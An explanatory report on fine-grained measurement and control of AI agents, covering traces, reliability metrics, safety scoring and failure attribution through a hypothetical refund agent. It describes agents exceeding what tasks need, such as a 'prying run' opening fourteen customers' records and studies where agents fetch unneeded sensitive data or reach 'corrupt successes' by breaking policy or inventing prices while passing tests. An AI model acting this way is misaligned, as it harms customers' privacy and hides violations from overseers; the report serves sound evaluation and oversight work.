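# Fine-Grained Measurement and Control of AI Agent Behaviour

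## AI agents and what fine-grained measurement and control mean

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. For example, a chatbot can explain how to claim a refund, while an agent can look up the order, refund the money and email the customer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that people already use agents to write software, conduct business and run everyday errands. Most tests of agents look only at the finished result, and most controls either allow a whole class of actions or stop the agent. Fine-grained measurement and control would apply to individual runs, individual actions and the model's internal computation.

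The category has blurry edges. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, found no agreed definition of an agent and listed four properties that make a system more "agentic": complex goals, a complex environment, independent planning, and direct action without a human in between. (Whether agency is a quantity that anyone can measure is a separate and harder matter.)

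### How an agent works

The model inside an agent only produces output such as text. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A tool is a function, such as a database query or a web search, that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's instruction with a list of available tools and sends this prompt to the model. The model responds with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. After a request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls between one instruction and the final message.

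A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. It has four tools, which let it read orders, read customer records, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived cracked. The scaffold passes the complaint and the shop's refund policy to the model, which responds with a request to read the order. The result shows one kettle, priced at £38 and delivered four days ago. The model then requests the customer's record, issues the refund and sends a confirmation email, each in a separate response. In its last message, it reports that the case is closed.

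That is one run, an agent's attempt at one task from instruction to end. A step is one unit of a run, such as a model response, a tool call or a message to another agent. The kettle run has nine steps, made up of five responses and four tool calls. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give the trajectory a mathematical form. Each turn $i$ has an action $A_i$, an observation $O_i$ (a tool's result or a user's reply) and an environment state $E_i$, which holds both the history so far and the contents of the database. The model draws each action from a probability distribution:

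$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools. The agent samples each action, so the same complaint can produce different trajectories on different days. Each sample depends on the history, so a strange result early in a run can change what the agent does much later. The agent sees the database only through its tool calls.

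A trace is the stored record of a trajectory, and it may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) uses "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, which is harmless in a test where the developer records everything, but the difference matters elsewhere. In Codex, the scaffold receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block, so a user who saves the whole exchange still can't read the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, replaces older history with a summary when the conversation grows too long. Developers can archive the full transcript first, and they need to if they want a complete record of the run.

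### Two runs, one refund

Suppose the shop's agent handles the kettle complaint twice, each time in an identical copy of the shop's systems. The clean run goes as described above. In the other, the prying run, the model searches customer records by surname, opens all fourteen results, which include addresses and purchase histories, and picks out the right one. It then refunds £38 and sends the same email. Both runs leave the shop's database in the same state.

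An outcome score measures only whether the agent completed the task, so both runs get full marks. Real benchmarks such as *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service, work this way. In one of its retail tasks, the agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the correct return of an item and its messages to the user contain two correct figures. What the agent reads along the way doesn't affect the score. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) still treats a single check on the final state as the standard way to report τ-bench results, though it acknowledges that the check ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

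Scoring this way makes sense because many different trajectories can lead to a correct refund, and a test that requires one of them will fail agents that found another. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The habit also partly reflects how unreliable earlier agents were. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues held in May 2024, an agent asked to reserve a library book reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Testers could learn most of what mattered about such agents from the result. When an agent usually finishes the job, there is more to ask about how it does so.

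In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often a successful result hides violations by the agent. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and split each agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user. Only writes change the database. A model acting as judge then examined the transcripts for violations such as breaking the company's policy or inventing a price. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were "corrupt", meaning the agent reached the right end state but committed at least one violation. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but with corrupt successes removed, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27%.

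Those figures need careful interpretation because the method gives a misquoted policy the same weight as a forbidden refund, and the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested and had the cleanest results. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and upheld about 94% to 95% of them, but reviewing flagged cases cannot reveal violations the judge missed. The method might not catch the prying run, because its check on personal data covers only whether the agent exposed any, and all three models had perfect scores on it. An agent that opened fourteen records without disclosing their contents would also pass, unless the shop's written policy forbade the look-ups.

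*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested for almost exactly this behaviour, using 1,182 ordinary tasks with synthetic records. An agent could complete each task without accessing certain sensitive data. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory values and can request either those two fields or every field, which would also return the patient's national identity number and home address. The study examined what each tool call returned rather than the agent's final answer. All ten agents fetched sensitive data that the task did not need, in 7% to 52% of cases, even though there was no attacker and no trick in the instructions. The rate was slightly higher among the tasks that agents completed, so keeping only successful runs does not remove the problem. The standard is strict, since it counts data that would merely help to confirm an answer as unneeded, and a conscientious human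 clerk would sometimes fail to meet it. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

Checking individual steps does not guarantee that a tester will notice the prying, either. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks both the final state and the tool calls. The agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. The test is just an illustration, but it lists only required calls and does not forbid extra look-ups, so the prying run, suitably adapted, would pass.

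### Four questions that define "fine-grained"

Seeing more detail is only part of what makes a tool fine-grained. Four questions cover the rest:

1. What is the smallest unit that someone observes: the result, the run, the step or the model's internal state?
2. How soon do they observe it: before release, during the run or afterwards?
3. Can they trace an act to a cause and to a responsible party?
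4. Can they change one act without stopping the rest?

At the level of results, the shop can see that £38 reached the right customer. At the level of runs, it can use reliability metrics to compare attempts and see how much they vary. At the level of steps, it can see that one search returned fourteen records. Researchers also study the model's internal state, which is the numbers it computes on the way to a response. They try to read properties from these numbers with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose.

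Most tests measure only near the top of that scale. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026. Four score every turn, ten score intermediate milestones, and the other 30 score the whole trajectory once, at the end. This is largely because finer scoring takes time and money. A run can exceed a hundred steps, a human annotator may need hours just to understand a task's rules, and using a strong model as the annotator gets expensive. The survey is not exhaustive, and it covers tests of problem-solving ability, so it does not show how finely safety tests measure.

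How the shop can use an observation depends on when it is made. If a test before release shows that the agent tends to search by surname, the shop can fix the search tool. During a run, a monitoring program can hold the search before the agent opens any records. If someone reads the log on Friday, the agent has already opened thirteen customers' data for no reason.

Tracing an act to its cause is harder than recording it. The model may favour broad searches, or the shop may never have built a way to look up a customer by order number, so that the surname search was the best option available. The cause matters for responsibility because different parties control different pieces. The provider is the company that develops a model or agent and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. In the formula above, $\pi$ comes from the provider and, in the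 shop's case, the deployer chose $\mathcal{T}$. The action depends on both, so a record of the action alone will not show whose piece was at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what providers and deployers know about each other's parts.

Software for changing a single act already exists. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach hooks, small programs that run at set points in the loop and can reject a single tool call before it runs. The model receives the rejection in place of a result and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot proceed. In the prying run, a hook could reject the surname search, the model could ask for the record attached to the order, and the customer would still get the £38. An off switch would also have protected the thirteen strangers, but it would have left the complaint unresolved. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*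 (2026) warns, however, that a restriction can push an agent onto a path that nobody anticipated.

### Measurement without control, and control without measurement

Measurement means finding out what an agent does or tends to do, and control means changing what it does or can do. People often use "oversight" to mean both, but an organization can have one without the other.

Suppose the shop stores every tool call and someone reads the log each Friday. This is measurement at the level of the step, and the reader will see exactly which fourteen records the agent opened. But reading the log cannot undo that access, and nothing stops the agent from running the same search on Monday. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that clearing an agent's memory afterwards can make a later leak less likely but cannot change the fact that the agent obtained the data.

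Or suppose the shop keeps no log but rebuilds the customer-record tool so that it returns only the record attached to the order in question. The agent can no longer look through other customers' records, but the shop can't tell whether it still tries to, or how many legitimate refunds fail because the kettle was a gift and the order is in someone else's name.

Control does depend on measurement in one respect, because without it nobody knows whether a control works. Zhang and colleagues tried the easiest control to apply, a privacy instruction in the prompt, on five agents. It lowered the rate of unneeded access by about 4 to 13 percentage points, but every agent's rate stayed above half its original level. They recommend limits on what the tools can return, much like the rebuilt record tool, but did not test such limits.

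### The existing tools and the claim against them

Most measurement and control of AI agents currently relies on six kinds of tool. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they usually yield a success rate. In adversarial tests before release, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, for example with a complaint that contains hidden instructions to refund everyone. Logs store traces for people to read later. Monitors are people or programs that check an agent's steps for signs of trouble, sometimes during the run. Permissions determine which tools and data the agent may use. Human approval means that a person must agree to an action before the agent takes it.

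The claim under examination is that these tools are too coarse for agents, and that regulation suffers for it.

The technical side of the claim has some merit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that the breaches organisations worry about are often properties of a sequence of actions, while ordinary access control rarely takes earlier actions into account. The refund agent is allowed to read customer records and send emails. If it reads one customer's address and emails it to another customer, each action is permitted but the sequence is a breach. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) adds that an agent can stay within its permissions and still pick a more powerful tool than the task needs. Labelling the tools by their power often only delays that choice, particularly after a weaker tool has failed.

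However, practice is becoming more fine-grained. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses the transcripts of its agent tests as well as the pass rates, partly because a software bug can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise solve. Hooks that reject a single call also provide fine-grained control, at least for a deployer who knows which calls to reject.

In a study of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules designed for conventional AI fit agents poorly. An off switch, for instance, works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. But they also blame the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation, the division of enforcement between national and EU authorities, and a shortage of public money and expertise. So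 even if the tools are too coarse, that may not be the main reason regulation struggles, and better traces would help little if regulators have nobody to read them.

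## Success rates and reliability across repeated runs

A mean success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes, does not show how the agent reached each result or how much the results vary when it repeats a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for what the mean leaves out. They cover four dimensions: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with disturbances), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules).

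### What an 80% success rate can hide

Suppose a shop has two refund agents that each handle five kinds of complaint many times, and each succeeds 80% of the time overall. The steady agent always gets four kinds right and always fails on the fifth, say refunds for gifts. The erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every kind. The shop can work around the steady agent's weakness by sending gift refunds to a person, but it can't do that with the erratic agent because any complaint might be one of the failures.

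Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with outcome consistency:

$$c_t = (2s_t - 1)^2, \qquad C_{\text{out}} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_T}{T}$$

Here $s_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, $c_t$ is that task's score and $T$ is the number of tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The steady agent gets $(2 \times 1 - 1)^2 = 1$ on four tasks and $(2 \times 0 - 1)^2 = 1$ on the fifth, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent gets $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.36.

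An agent's results can vary considerably between runs of the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37%. Its overall score, however, had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points between full passes through the benchmark, because the lucky and unlucky runs mostly cancelled out. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) similarly found that full reruns moved two agents' mean scores by only about a point and left their ranking unchanged. This stability helps when comparing agents, but a customer who depends on a single run may still get a failure on a task the agent sometimes completes.

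The preprint's formula for outcome consistency needed correcting because it scored a task 0 unless all its runs had the same outcome, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper* for the preprint's models therefore understates their consistency.

The corrected formula errs a little in the other direction when there are few runs. If a task's true success rate is $p$ and the agent attempts it $K$ times, the expected score is

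$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.49 rather than 0.36, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 rather than 0. Princeton chose the formula to describe the runs it observed, not to estimate the underlying rate, but the difference matters to readers who want to predict an agent's behaviour.

### Paths, disturbances and confidence

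Two further metrics compare the trajectories of each pair of runs on the same task. Distributional trajectory consistency looks at how often each type of action occurs:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\left(\mathbf{p}^{(i)}_t, \mathbf{p}^{(j)}_t\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two runs use the same mix of actions and reaches its maximum when they have none in common. Sequential trajectory consistency looks at order instead. It uses the edit distance $d_{\text{lev}}$, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence:

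$$C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_{\text{lev}}\left(\mathbf{a}^{(i)}_t, \mathbf{a}^{(j)}_t\right)}{\max\left(|\mathbf{a}^{(i)}_t|, |\mathbf{a}^{(j)}_t|\right)}$$

Suppose a second run of the kettle case swaps the first two of the clean run's four actions, so the agent reads the customer's record before the order. The mix of actions is the same, so $C^{d}_{\text{traj}}$ is 1. $C^{s}_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions among four actions.

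Both metrics could miss the prying run, in which the agent opened fourteen customers' records. If the shop labels actions by tool and the surname search returns all fourteen records in one call, the prying run has the same four actions in the same order as the clean one. The prying run differs only in using a surname instead of a customer reference as the argument of one call, and a comparison of action types ignores arguments.

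The last consistency metric, resource consistency, measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs.

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under one type of disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are tool faults, changes in the format of data and tools, and rewordings of the task.

To measure predictability, the testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate, for example whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two and is calculated as 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result.

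The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Safety has two metrics. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule, according to an AI judge that can itself make mistakes. Harm severity, $S_{\text{harm}}$, is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each rule-breaking run, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Together they give

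$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 runs a day with 99% compliance, so it breaks a rule in 100 of them. If those violations are of medium severity on average, its safety score is $1 - 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$. If the agent scores 0.85 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.85 to about 0.89 despite these violations. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

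The combined safety score can also be misleading on its own. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs, so a deployer needs to see both the violation rate and the severity.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

The four dimensions come from industries where failures can kill people. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and manufacturers test aircraft equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for reactor computers and has modelled thousands of ways a reactor can fail. Aviation regulators sort failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

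Engineers in these fields define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that AI agents currently have none of these, and they offer their scores as a first step towards calculating reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set a stricter standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, where they hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer be valid whenever someone changes the model, a prompt or a tool. They would add two dimensions, recoverability and governability. They also want incident reports to state exposure, such as the number of tool calls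 or hours of work, because a failure rate can't be calculated without it.

Agent tests fall far short of aviation's standard of evidence. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a violation, testers can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about $3/n$. An agent with no violations in 130 runs could still have a rate of 2.3%, which would mean 230 violations a day at the shop. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. Repeated runs of the same few tasks aren't fully independent, so in practice it would need even more.

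### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, the customer-service simulation. They used 26 of its airline tasks and excluded the remaining 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

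Under the protocol, each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the testers set the model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its output. For the robustness tests, they injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, changed field names and date formats, and used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, including typos.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, averaged across the two benchmarks. Higher is better throughout.

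| Dimension | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Trajectory, distributional | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Trajectory, sequential | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Resource | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Prompt | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier | 0.43 | 0.84 |
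| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents coped well with faults, though the test may have been easy. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives an error. If the experiment ran that way, agents received an error in only about 2% of calls. Agents handled paraphrased questions less well. According to Princeton's *Provider* page on Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy when the GAIA questions were reworded, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%.

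Calibration improved a lot between model generations, but discrimination did not. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash had better calibration than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.79 against 0.63) but worse discrimination (0.57 against 0.77). The newer model's average confidence was closer to its average success rate, but its confidence in a particular answer was a poor predictor of whether that answer was right. An organization that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs good discrimination to identify them.

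Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. OpenAI's models show this pattern on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for the model, which was released in December 2025. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829 for its successor, released in April 2026. These figures fit three runs of each task rather than the five in the protocol. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so accuracy rose by 19 points while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by one.

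The overall comparison is less clear-cut because accuracy and reliability started at different levels. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the oldest model in the study an accuracy of 20.5% and a reliability of 0.70, while GPT-5.5 reaches 79.5% and 0.89. Accuracy rose by about three-quarters of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability by a little over 60%. More than four-fifths of the reliability gain comes from the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy once an agent succeeds more than half the time. GPT-5.5's Brier score was about 0.84, the same as it would have received by reporting 79.5% confidence after every task.

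Outcome consistency isn't independent of accuracy either, since an agent that nearly always fails is nearly always consistent. In the GAIA results in Princeton's *Benchmark*, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has 79.2% accuracy. An accuracy of 12.9% guarantees an outcome consistency of at least 0.55. Some of the apparent lack of progress therefore reflects old models that failed consistently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own metric. Measuring the share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt avoids the problem, because consistent failure doesn't raise the score.

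Accuracy gains don't automatically bring consistency. Among the models added for the final version of their study, Princeton researchers found small reliability gains on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The newest model they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models from the second half of the year. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect agents to reach full reliability in three years, as a straight-line projection of their early results would suggest, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

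### Is a varied path a fault?

An agent scores lower on the trajectory metrics whenever its path varies between runs, even when several paths are good. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a fixed path makes an agent's work easier to audit and reverse, but suggest dropping these metrics for creative or open-ended work.

Some researchers train agents to vary how they complete a task. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent trained with a standard method used the same six actions in all eight runs to clean a ladle and return it to the table. Training for diversity produced several routes and raised the average length only to 6.25 actions. An agent with several routes can switch to another if one is blocked, but it would score lower on trajectory consistency.

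Variation is more useful as a warning sign, although the evidence is mixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 traces from six models and found that agents did worse where their choice and order of tools varied, while variation in tool-call arguments made no significant difference. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agreement between runs on the second action predicted a correct majority answer barely better than chance, and that agreement on the final answer was a better predictor. These results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns a whole sequence of tool calls and the second a single early step. Neither study shows that variation causes failure, since a hard task could produce both.

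Variation in arguments may not harm task success but may still matter a great deal for privacy. The prying run and the clean run differ in this way.

### What repetition costs

The preprint's results come from 500 benchmark passes across 14 models and two benchmarks, or about 18 passes per model on each benchmark. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* lists the 2025 cost of one GAIA pass with Claude Opus 4 as $665.89, and Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)* lists a pass at $1,306.85. At those prices, a full reliability profile of one model on one benchmark would cost between $12,000 and $24,000. A large developer can afford that, but it is a lot for a small deployer who changes a prompt every week and should retest each time.

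Testers need many more runs to detect smaller improvements in accuracy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes to detect and a 1-point gain about 36.

For estimating how well a model would do on new tasks, repetition helps less than one might expect. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

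$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

The uncertainty in an average success rate comes from variation in difficulty between problems and variation between runs of the same problem. Running each problem more times reduces only the uncertainty from the second source. Across 99 programming problems, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most, so the money was usually better spent on new problems. Two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate how much each source contributed.

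Zhou and colleagues tested single answers rather than agents, and their models either passed every run or failed every run on about 80% of the problems. Agents can be much less consistent, as DeepSWE-preview was, and repeated runs should then be more informative. A single run can't measure consistency, because every task then counts as perfectly consistent. A sensible compromise is to run every task two or three times and add runs where results differ or mistakes would have serious consequences. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends extra runs in these cases.

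### How to weight the dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally by default but say that users may choose other weights, which can change the ranking. On GAIA, one agent narrowly beats Gemini 3.5 Flash on overall reliability because it is more consistent and more robust, but doubling the weight of predictability reverses their order. Most agents also score close to the maximum on robustness, so a third of the overall score does little to distinguish them. Discrimination, which a deployer needs to hand doubtful cases to a person, has no weight of its own.

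No set of weights will suit every use. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but a shop that lets an agent issue refunds unattended probably can't. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unpredictability stops mattering for high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* keeps the metrics separate instead of weighting them. It has testers set a minimum for each before the runs begin, which also prevents anyone from adjusting the standard after seeing the scores. Claude 3 Haiku's results on τ-bench show why separate minimums are useful. Its overall reliability of 0.70 looks mediocre rather than alarming, but its compliance was 0.36, so it broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of its runs.

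## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but a developer who wants to fix it needs to know where a particular run went wrong. In failure attribution, researchers use the trace of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step that decided the outcome. Most of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles, such as planning, searching and coding, pass work to one another. "Responsible" here means only that the agent took the decisive step and does not refer to legal liability.

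### What makes a step decisive

The usual definition is counterfactual. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the trajectory $\tau$ completes the task and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it fails. Take a failed trajectory, keep everything before step $t$ as it was, replace the faulty action at $t$ with a correct one, and let the system carry on from there. Call the new trajectory $\tilde{\tau}^{(t)}$. If it succeeds, step $t$ was a decisive error. The step to find is the earliest of these:

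$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(t)}) = 1\}$$

The responsible agent, $m^*$, is the one that acted at step $t^*$. In the kettle run, if the model requests a refund of £83 instead of £38 at step 5 and makes no other mistake, then $t^* = 5$, because correcting the figure at that step would make the run succeed.

Researchers usually give the trace to a judge, which is a model that reads it and names a culprit. They score the judge in two ways over $N$ failed traces:

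$$\text{Agent accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{m}_n = m^*_n], \qquad \text{Step accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{t}_n = t^*_n]$$

The hats mark the judge's answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two sides match and 0 otherwise. Step accuracy is stricter because one agent usually takes many steps. In the longer traces of Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, runs average 29 steps but fewer than six agents, so a random guess is roughly five times as likely to pick the right agent as the right step. A judge can also blame the right agent for the wrong reason.

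Step accuracy is the stricter score, but it can be higher than agent accuracy when the judge names the agent and the step in separate answers, since the judge can then get the step right and the agent wrong. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 72.4% of one benchmark's traces and the right agent in 65.0%.

### Two errors, either of them enough

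Now suppose the refund agent makes two mistakes. At step 5 it refunds £83 instead of £38, and at step 7 it sends the confirmation email to a stranger. The shop counts the run as a success only if the customer receives both the right sum and the email.

The run still fails if a developer corrects the refund and the agent then sends the same email, or if the developer corrects only the email, because the £83 has already gone out. No single correction makes the run succeed, so there is no decisive error and $t^*$ does not exist. Jin and colleagues describe the root-cause step as unique by definition, but this is true only when such a step exists. If the shop had assigned refunds to one agent and emails to another, neither would count as responsible, although both made mistakes.

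This problem is worse because the agent samples its actions. After a corrected refund, it might happen to address the email properly on one rerun but not the next, so whether step 5 counts as decisive would change too.

A developer could look for the smallest set of steps that makes the run succeed when they are corrected together, which here is steps 5 and 7. This works, but long runs require many tests, since a run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs.

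*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the shop cannot recall the money, that is step 5. This definition does identify a step, but a developer who fixes only step 5 will still have an agent that emails strangers. The definition also takes account of each agent's job. If the shop had a checking agent whose role was to catch wrong refunds before they went out, and it approved the £83, the decisive step would be that approval, since the run was recoverable until then. Under the earlier definition, it would be the request for £83 if the refund were the run's only mistake, so the correct label for a trace can depend on the benchmark.

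Experts disagree about which step failed even when they work from the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled every step of 289 traces and differed over the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expected the system to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. The paper therefore ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them as failures, so a developer can begin with the ones that everyone marked. This ranking suits the two-error run because both errors could reach the top of the list.

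In and colleagues go further and argue that earlier judges scored poorly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. They have a point, but accepting several answers also makes it easier to be right, and their judges did well when sampled several times. Some of the improvement must come from these easier conditions.

### From Who&When to TraceElephant

Who&When, published in 2025, contains 184 failed traces, of which 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58, mostly much longer, come from a hand-built system. Human annotators labelled one agent and one step in each trace as responsible for the failure. Judges searched the traces in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole trace and then names the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and decides whether that step was the mistake. In binary search, it picks the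 half of the trace that contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

Early results were poor. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, using the all-at-once method, named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's traces and the right step in 6.9%. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning models of the time generally scored below 10%. They trained a small model for the task that beat much larger ones by up to 18 percentage points.

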